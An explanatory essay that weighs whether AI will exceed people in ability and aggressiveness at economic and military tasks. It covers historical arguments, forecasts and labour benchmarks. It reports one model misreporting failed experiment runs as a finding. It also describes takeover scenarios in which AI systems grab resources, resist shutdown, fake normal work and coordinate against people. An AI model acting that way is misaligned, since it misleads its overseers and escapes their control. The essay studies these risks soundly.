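# Whether AI systems will surpass human intelligence and aggressiveness in economic and military tasks

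## The two claims and the argument that joins them

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) often contain two claims. One is that machines will do economic and military work better than people, from trading shares and writing software to flying combat aircraft and planning campaigns. The other is that machines will be more aggressive than people, meaning readier to gain something by harming, threatening or overriding others when milder options are open. Writers tend to treat the two as one, usually by analogy with human dominance over other species. But the first claim is about ability and the second is about inclination, so either could be true of a machine without the other.

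The difference matters in practice. Wealth and armed force largely determine which group gets its way when groups disagree, and a group that usually gets its way is dominant. If machines came to produce most of the wealth and operate most of the weapons, people would stay dominant only as long as the machines kept doing what people wanted. A government that expected very able but obedient machines would worry mostly about who gives them orders. If it expected machines that pursue their own advantage, changing the people in charge would not help much, and it would have to ask how developers train such systems and whether they should build them at all.

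What people order a machine to do is separate from what the machine is inclined to do, but the two are easily confused. If an air-defence battery fires early because its commanders set it to, the early firing is evidence about the commanders' inclinations rather than the machine's.

Most of the systems in the current debate are large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train them to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer who scores a trading program on profit alone will get more of whatever produces profit, including conduct nobody intended. This is one reason people worry about the inclinations of these systems as well as their skill. An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or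 a drone's controls, to take a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Superintelligence is the usual word for a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the argument that joins the two claims runs as follows:

1. Machines will exceed people at the tasks that confer wealth and force.
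2. Human dominance rests on being best at those tasks.
3. Advanced AI systems will be readier than people to press an advantage.
4. So people may lose control.

Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, has made nearly the whole argument. In a summary of a lecture Hinton gave at Oxford in 2024, Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema Magazine, writes that digital systems can run as many identical copies that pool what each one learns, so they will come to know far more than any person. According to the summary, when superintelligent systems compete, those that seize the most resources become the smartest, and the pressure to survive makes the most intelligent systems the most aggressive as well. It also says that history offers little evidence of a lesser intelligence escaping domination by a greater one. The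 wording about aggression is Gardels's. Hinton himself closed by saying that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably could not stop it, which leaves open whether it would want to.

The first premise is about performance on tasks, so it can hold even if machines are not conscious, do not think as people do, and are not individually geniuses. Holden Karnofsky illustrates this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose that around 2036 a company trains the first system able to do anything a remote worker can do. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the same computing power could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US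 armed forces, and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. The exact number of copies depends heavily on how much more computing power training is assumed to take than running, and remote work does not cover every military or economic task. Still, a large number of copies can make up for a lack of individual brilliance, so the premise is easier to satisfy than talk of superintelligence suggests.

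The second premise is a historical claim that people, though weaker and slower than many animals, hold the top position because they are more intelligent. The argument also needs a general rule that whoever is best at the relevant tasks becomes dominant, and human dominance over other species is a single case of that rule. Being best at a task also does not guarantee keeping what it yields. A fund manager may be a far better investor than any of the clients and still not own their money, and generals who could easily overthrow a government mostly take its orders. AI systems that earn and fight for their owners add to the owners' wealth and force. For the systems themselves to become dominant, they would have to stop handing over what they gain, or the owners would have to lose the practical ability to direct them.

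Premise 3 explains why the systems might stop, and authors disagree about where the readiness would come from. Hinton attributes it to competition. In BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he imagined two chatbots, one slightly more self-interested than the other. The more self-interested one grabs more data centres because it knows they can make it smarter, and then "the most competitive one wins". *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015), published in the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, instead warns against picturing machines with human emotions and political agendas. It points to computer worms such as "I Love You" in 2000 and "Code Red" soon after, which affected economies and defence departments. The worms had no hostile intent of their own, only simple goals that people had given them. A far more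 capable system with a goal might take resources and resist shutdown simply because both help it reach the goal.

By 2026 Hinton was putting more emphasis on developers' choices. As Lichtenberg reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026), Hinton told a New York audience that companies' race to make the smartest possible AI would probably produce beings that "aren't nice" towards people. He added that "there's a lot more to a being than intelligence", and that developers could still make systems that care about people, though nobody was putting much effort into it. On that view, the third premise is a forecast about what companies will choose to build, and different choices would make it false.

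The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that language models are not beings, and called them "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real ones. Lichtenberg wrote that if Marcus is right, much of the urgency disappears. That conclusion seems hasty, because a system can empty a bank account or launch a missile without feeling anything. Whether it has feelings does matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) considered a similar objection, that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives.

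The third premise is also stronger than the conclusion requires. With a large enough advantage, machines would not have to be more willing than people to use it. People who are not unusually aggressive drain marshes without much thought for what lives in them. Evidence that AI systems are milder than people would therefore weaken the argument but not refute it.

Most of the dispute over the conclusion is about whether people could intervene in time. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems would turn on people and asks only what would happen if they did. One common reply is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky answers that the systems could recruit or threaten human allies who would rent property for them, or could fake normal work on a company's computers while using them for something else. Another reply is that many companies and governments would have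 AI and would keep one another in check. Karnofsky answers that this would not help if the systems coordinated with each other against people. That is a large assumption, since systems that rivals build for opposed purposes have no evident reason to take the same side. Karnofsky states the assumption at the start, supposing that "for some weird reason" people keep designing systems that conspire, and the essay works best as an argument about the systems' ability alone.

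### Four combinations

Sorting the possibilities by ability and aggressiveness gives four cases.

| | No more aggressive than people | More aggressive than people |
|---|---|---|
| **Less able than people at economic and military tasks** | Machines are ordinary tools. People keep control, and harm comes from accidents and from the uses people choose. | Machines are a local danger. They may do serious damage before people stop them, but people can stop them. |
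| **More able than people at those tasks** | People depend on machines for income and defence. How they fare depends on how the machines, or whoever commands them, treat them. | Machines can take control and are inclined to. This is the case that the joined argument predicts. |

A vicious guard dog need not be very capable, and a brilliant accountant may be gentle, so neither claim implies the other. But if Hinton is right about competition, being greedier makes a system more capable, and the two traits would rise together.

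Very capable machines could still be dangerous even if they were not at all aggressive. Obedient machines that could defeat any human army would give enormous power to whoever commanded them, and people who no longer did the work of an economy would have little left to bargain with. People could lose control by coming to depend on machines, even if no machine ever used its advantage against them.

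The table also simplifies ability, which is uneven. A system might be far better than people at breaking into computer networks and useless at holding a village. The table doesn't account for human orders either. The worms that Eshelman and Derrick listed were neither able nor aggressive by human standards, and they did damage because people wrote and released them.

### Butler, Good and Warwick

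The idea that machines might succeed people is much older than the electronic computer, and in one early version the machines were not aggressive. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler, signing himself Cellarius, argued that people were creating their own successors as the dominant creatures on earth. They were doing so by giving machines a self-regulating power that would be to machines what intellect had been to the human race. Butler predicted that these machines would have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice" and would never suffer from ambition. He thought people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off for it.

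Butler expected machines to treat people kindly mainly out of mutual interest, because machines needed people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. That reason no longer holds once machines can do these things for themselves, and Butler saw the problem, since machinery was already helping to make machinery. The only aggression in the letter in The Press is human. The letter ends by calling, at least half in jest, for "war to the death" against every machine.

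Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, brought in unemployment and the rivalry between states. In a 1962 essay, he predicted that robots would be efficient enough to put people out of work, and he saw a danger that separate machines would come into conflict unless there was only one, under the control of the United Nations. He was still cheerful about the prospect. If America and Russia built the first two machines, he supposed, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He did consider that a machine might be selfish, but his concern was that it might not want to design a better machine to replace it.

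Three years after that essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened with the statement that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control, so he did not assume that a highly able machine would be docile.

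Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at Reading University, made the full argument in a book, *March of the Machines*, and in an article published the day after it. In the article, *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) argued that people are dominant because of their intelligence and that machines will exceed it. Intelligent networks with no physical reach could still take over banking, the stock exchange and trade, and with a military presence they could do much more. Warwick imagined a defence system that responds to an attack by launching missiles or pilotless fighters without human action. If it were intelligent, it might decide to fire before the enemy did, particularly if the enemy also had an intelligent system, and the side with the more intelligent system would win. People could not simply switch their machines off, because that would leave their own side exposed.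 The book adds that economic incentives drive automation and that arms races push robotic weapons towards greater autonomy.

The dilemma over the off switch is real, and it doesn't require the machine to be malicious. Neither does the first strike, because a system ordered to defend its side could fire first if waiting is dangerous. But Warwick ends with a life of slavery, human farms and human pets, and nothing in the military example supports that conclusion. For that to happen, machines would have to need something from people that they could not get more easily in another way.

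John Durant, who reviewed the book for the New Statesman, thought Warwick had the relationship backwards, since people use computers. That was a fair description of 1997, but it leaves open what happens when machines act for long stretches without direction. Don Braben complained in New Scientist that Warwick never defined intelligence, although everything in the book depends on it. Braben's complaint is easier to answer, because an argument about wealth and force doesn't need a definition of intelligence. It can rest on which paid and military tasks machines perform better than people.

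## Grounds for expecting machines to exceed human ability

The general case that machines will outperform people is based on what brains and computers are rather than on test results from existing machines, so it would stand even if today's systems were poor. It is better at showing that machines could outperform people than at showing when they will, and it gives little guidance about particular jobs, such as running a warehouse or defending a harbour.

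### Chalmers's three steps

The most careful version comes from a philosopher, David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010). It has three steps:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

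Chalmers calls the steps equivalence, extension and amplification. He allows centuries for the first and decades for each of the others. All three depend on people and machines being free to use their abilities, which a nuclear war or a ban on the research could prevent.

Two arguments support the claim that AI can match human intelligence. The first is that the brain is a physical organ whose parts obey natural laws. If engineers could simulate those parts closely enough, the simulation would behave roughly as a person does, and that would be human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

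The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer could do everything a human mind does. Chalmers replies that the machine need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses some unusual quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses it too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a perfect simulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour.

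So human-level performance is physically possible, unless some non-physical part of the mind does something no machine can copy. This doesn't show how soon machines will reach it, because evolution had an enormous amount of time and perhaps, as Chalmers concedes, a great deal of luck. He wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

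Whether developers can take a human-level system beyond human ability depends on how they build it, because some methods lead no further. Chalmers gives the example of human reproduction, which people cannot improve to produce more intelligent children. Similarly, making a brain simulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the brain it copies. With machine learning, developers can improve the learning procedure or train for longer. Today's language models come from machine learning, so the case for going beyond human level looks stronger now than it did in 2010, when nobody knew which method would work. To reject it, a sceptic would have to believe that intelligence has a limit close to the human level, or that people can build machines as intelligent as themselves but no more so. Either would be a strange coincidence. Cost is a more ordinary obstacle, since investors might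 stop paying before machines had gone far past people if each improvement cost ten times as much as the one before.

Amplification is a more exact form of Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose people build a system more intelligent than they are by some ratio δ, this system builds another that is better by at least the same ratio, and so on. After *n* generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. With gains of 10% per generation, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Diminishing returns would make this thesis false. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then to 2.5% and so on, the total increase would never exceed about 21%.

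Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing helped invent the computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. The example gives this some support, but Turing also drew on colleagues and centuries of mathematics, so it is weak evidence of what extra intelligence achieves by itself.

Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence", which deals with Braben's complaint about Warwick's book. This version needs one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to whatever people care about. His examples of the latter include doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world. The link can be quite loose, because a machine that is a superb programmer but a poor general might still be able to build a good general. That is plausible for tasks that engineers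 can easily simulate and score, such as air combat. It is less plausible for occupying a town, because nobody can repeat the exercise a million times to see what works.

Chalmers thought that if anything stopped the process, it would most likely be a decision by people or the machines themselves not to continue. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would probably not block such research, because another country might then succeed first.

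### What computers have that brains lack

AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety, lists several physical advantages that machines could have over people. One is size, since a computer can fill a warehouse while a human head has to fit through the birth canal. Another is speed. Signals in a computer can travel millions of times faster than signals in a brain, so a machine with enough computing power could do the same thinking in a millionth of the time.

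The speed advantage is already large, though nowhere near a millionfold. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take the writer, an experienced forecaster, a week. For a 40-hour week, that is 80 times as fast. The forecaster considers the models' judgement generally worse than people's, but finds that judgement matters less when a machine has time to look everything up. Speed helps less when the work involves waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, such as for a drug trial to finish or a crop to grow.

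Because AI systems can be copied, they can work in large numbers as well as quickly. Karnofsky's several hundred million remote workers were hypothetical, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a newer estimate by the research group Epoch AI that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. This is an upper bound and assumes that the agents run on cheap models, so it does not imply 2 billion agents with expert ability. Copies also tend to share faults. If a model misreads a certain kind of document, a million copies of it will too, whereas a million people would make more varied mistakes.

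Machines can also practise in ways that people cannot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how start-ups wipe a forecasting system's memory, give it only the information available at some past date, and ask it to predict what happened next. They can then change its instructions and run the same questions again. A human forecaster who knows how an election ended cannot honestly forecast it again. The method needs many questions with known answers, which are plentiful for elections and share prices but scarce for wars between major powers.

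AISafety.info adds that machines work without rest, and that the training that improves their intelligence could also improve their determination and courage. One reader objected that courage can be bad for business, because bold ventures sometimes lose money. The objection shows that more of a trait is not always better, but it only slightly weakens the argument, since developers could train a system to be bold in some situations and cautious in others.

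### What it would mean to surpass people

Whether machines surpass people depends on which people they are compared with. Chalmers's definitions run from the average person to the best one, and even the best person is a specialist. Humanity's Last Exam, a test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that human experts score around 90%, but only in their own fields. The best model scored 8.3% when the test came out in January 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A physicist would probably still beat that score in physics, but no single person could come close to it across the whole exam.

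An employer or an army can hire many specialists, so it is often fairer to compare a machine with a team than with one person. The machine's range of skills then matters mainly because using it is cheaper and avoids the trouble of coordinating people.

AI systems can surpass the best people at one task without surpassing them at all tasks. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time in September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still uncertain how well they do at conditional questions, such as how that result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Generals and investors mostly need answers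 to conditional questions, because they want to know what will follow from each action they might take.

The difference between a machine's best performance and its usual performance may matter even more. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. At its best, then, a machine working with one mathematician solved a problem that the whole profession had failed to solve for over a century and a half.

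An AI system can succeed in mathematics without being reliable, because a theorem is proved once a single attempt passes the checker, even after a thousand harmless failures. Air defence requires reliability, since one wrong identification among a thousand correct ones can cause an airliner to be shot down.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer questions that are easy for people. It contains 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each group was based on a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Of the 18 models tested on the full set, the top five answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough.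 Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeats and variants. Visual questions accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less on them than on text questions.

These figures show that the top models usually have the ability to answer correctly but fail to use it consistently. They don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers chose questions that models tend to miss. Inconsistency matters in long jobs because errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 5% of the time. In real work, systems can catch some of their own errors, so the true success rate is often higher.

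People are not perfectly reliable either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a test in which 70 people answered everyday reasoning questions, such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if Ali faces the city and then turns right. Each person was later asked the questions they had got wrong again. Their second answers were moderately consistent with their first, so many of the errors were not just momentary lapses. A machine that is right 86% of the time under strict conditions might therefore still be more reliable than the person it would replace, but only comparing them on the actual job would show whether it is.

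### Expert forecasts and their record

Researchers' forecasts of when machines will surpass people have moved much earlier since 2016. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2047. In the 2016 round, the date was 2061. In a newer round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site.

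The researchers surveyed estimated that every occupation could be automated by 2098, 56 years after their date for every task. Yet an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes a similar gap in the 2023 round to the time companies need to put machines to work. That can't be the whole explanation, because the question is about when automation becomes possible. More likely, people give different answers to differently worded questions about a future they can't picture clearly, in which case neither date is very reliable.

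The sample has weaknesses too. Portfolio reports that about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, leaving 1,580 for the analysis, and that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they publish less than they used to. The headline date also depends partly on the analysts' judgement at two steps. Respondents give a few probabilities for a few years, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves.

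Forecasts about the recent past are more informative because they can be checked against outcomes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a different group, whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened.

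| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
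| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | About 2054 | 2026 | Todd |

The forecast in the last row missed most strikingly. The researchers answered in December 2024, and their example was a Millennium problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Riemann hypothesis is on that list, and it was proved about 28 years earlier than they forecast.

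Some forecasts have also overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over all coding and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had little.

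Forecasters have been too cautious mainly about AI's test scores and revenue, and most of all about its progress in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Their record gives good reason to distrust confident claims that a capability is decades away, but it is weaker evidence about work that is hard to score, which includes much of management and most of war.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

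Good expected machines to design better machines, and AI systems now write much of the software that AI companies use. People dispute whether this has made progress faster. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organisational investment.

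Weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in recent gains.

The two statements can be reconciled. Progress tends to get harder as a field matures, so a laboratory might need increasing help from AI just to maintain its pace. AI could then be a major factor even though the index rises in a straight line. The October report is stronger evidence because it rests on measurements, while the November remark came in an interview. But a steady trend cannot show how fast the laboratory would have progressed without AI, and that comparison is needed to determine how much AI contributed.

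AI might write a great deal of a research team's code without speeding up its work much. If writing code takes half of the team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the other half still takes as long as before, so the whole project runs only about 1.8 times as fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, cites an Ars Technica report on a study that found this pattern in ordinary software work: coding agents produced more code, but human reviewers could not keep up, and companies did not finish more software. If machines became good enough to review and test one another's work without people, the remaining half would shrink too, and progress could speed up rather suddenly.

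Specialists are divided. Anthropic has warned that recursive self-improvement might be closer than many believe and wants the world to have the option of a pause, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that self-improvement has barely begun to have effects. Cotra's 2020 forecast for AI as capable as people centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late, and the essay finds that self-improvement contributed little to that error. In an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, 26% of researchers said that self-improving AI already exists, and slightly more than half thought that human-level AI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll had only 103 respondents, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

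Machines could surpass people at many tasks without improving themselves. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in the first nine months of 2026, while people at Google DeepMind were still directing most of the work. A strong feedback loop of self-improvement would mainly shorten the time people have to notice and correct problems.

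## Paid work: what machines do better and whether people keep a place

Most paid work is finished only when a client or an employer accepts it, so researchers test AI agents by giving them jobs that professionals have done and asking people whether they would accept the results. The best systems still fail most of these tests, though fewer than in 2025. Passing all of them would not necessarily put people out of work, because employment also depends on what machines cost and how companies hire.

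### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. The projects include floor plans, animated adverts, product designs and data analysis. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200, though some projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

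An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Evaluators compare this with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving evaluators a checklist for each project, but a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, so evaluators now judge the work as a whole.

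In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of 240 freelance projects, or 2.5%. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could score the rest. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives the figure as 15.8%, or about 38 of the full 240, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

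The top score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is 15.8%, but the index covers so few projects that chance alone could move that score by about five percentage points either way. The leaderboard has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current rate is probably higher.

Part of the rise came from bigger budgets and better tools. The early agents could spend at most $30 per project. Fable 5 could spend $150, work for up to 24 hours and use more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its drafts. An employer may care less about the source of the improvement than about its cost. If Fable 5 spent its full allowance on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with the average of $633 that the professionals charged. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and a sensible client would give the machine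 only work it does well, but the client would also have to pay someone to find the failures.

Flaws in AI work are hard to detect automatically. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. It was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work when human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and current agents are poor at using such software.

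Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the early agents' failures involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as truncated videos or missing files. Their successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Longer projects were not harder for the newer models. In minutes, they can produce digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Forecasts based on the length of tasks AI can complete may therefore work for programming but fail for freelance work in general.

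Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports an extreme case from software. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. Anthropic chose to publicise this demonstration, so it shows the model at its best.

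The automation rate covers only some kinds of remote work. The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to clients, such as tutoring, and jobs whose results take months to appear. It also leaves out back-end programming, which evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser and at which agents are comparatively good. The omissions therefore don't all push the result in the same direction.

The human standard may also be rather high, because freelancers supplied samples of their past work and probably chose ones they were proud of. The index does not measure how often a second freelancer would match the first, but that rate would surely be below 100%. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but when nearly every attempt fails, evaluators can agree on almost all of them and still disagree about the few good results.

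### Why exam scores are so much higher

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks that staff at their own organisation, Epoch AI, do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research projects. A rubric listed what an employee's work would have to get right. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric's items, yet a manager would have rejected or returned all of their results.

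Some of the mistakes undermined the whole task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. A rubric might deduct only a few points for this, but a reader who trusted the report would draw a false conclusion.

The test also becomes harder as machines improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. An average over the remaining tasks therefore leaves out work that machines already do. The remaining tasks are still difficult for even the newest models, and in a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard for employees.

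Scores depend heavily on how much a system has to get right before it receives any credit.

| Test | What earns credit | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | One correct answer | 74.2% (Fable 5.2, with tools) | Anthropic |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | One item on a task's rubric | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | Hong and colleagues |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole project that a client would accept | 15.8% (Fable 5) | Center for AI Safety |
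| AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects that last several weeks | Every criterion for a task | 3% (Fable 5) | The Decoder |

The tests use different models and material, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of scoring. But in the test behind the last row, the same model also met the highest share of individual criteria. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes how AA-Briefcase makes models search thousands of messages, transcripts and data files for what they need. An exam question, by contrast, contains nearly everything needed to answer it.

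Results from 2025 show most clearly how much context matters. OpenAI's GDPval test gave models tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compared the output with professionals' work without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to human performance in nearly every sector. But that autumn, no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The GDPval tasks came with a clear brief and all the background material. Models did less well in occupations where people have to work out what a client wants or build relationships.

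Hong and colleagues add that test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for particular tests. High exam scores still show that models already have the knowledge and reasoning needed for many jobs. They mostly need to get better at finding the relevant information, using software, noticing mistakes and judging what is good enough. If those skills improved together, models' work on many tasks could quickly go from barely failing to acceptable.

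### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

The economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may surpass people at every task, but he thinks most people could still have well-paid work (*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, 2024). When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, he stressed that he was calling this outcome possible, not certain. The blogger at Jabberwocking long thought that people would have no jobs if machines became better at all paid work, because a machine could also do any new job that people might move into.

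His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when each party does the work for which it gives up the least. IC² Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* gives the example of a busy executive who writes good emails but can still gain by having someone else write them, because her time is worth more on other work.

The same can hold for machines and people. Suppose an hour of computing produces ten product descriptions and an hour of human work produces four. If the computing could earn $100 an hour searching for new drugs, every description it writes costs $10 in lost drug research. A company would therefore pay a person up to $40 an hour to write four. But if computing is so plentiful that an extra hour rents for $1, a description costs ten cents and the person's hour is worth only 40 cents. In symbols, the most that an employer would pay is

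*w* = *r* × *h* / *m*

where *r* is the hourly rent of computing, *h* is what a person produces in an hour, and *m* is what the machine produces. The person is equally skilled in both cases. What changes is the value of the machine's other work.

If there are many kinds of work, people will move to whatever pays best, which is usually where machines have the smallest lead. Some customers also prefer a human. *On comparative advantage and AGI* mentions entertainment, professional sport and companionship, where it may not matter much that a machine performs better. Chess players still draw audiences although computers beat them easily.

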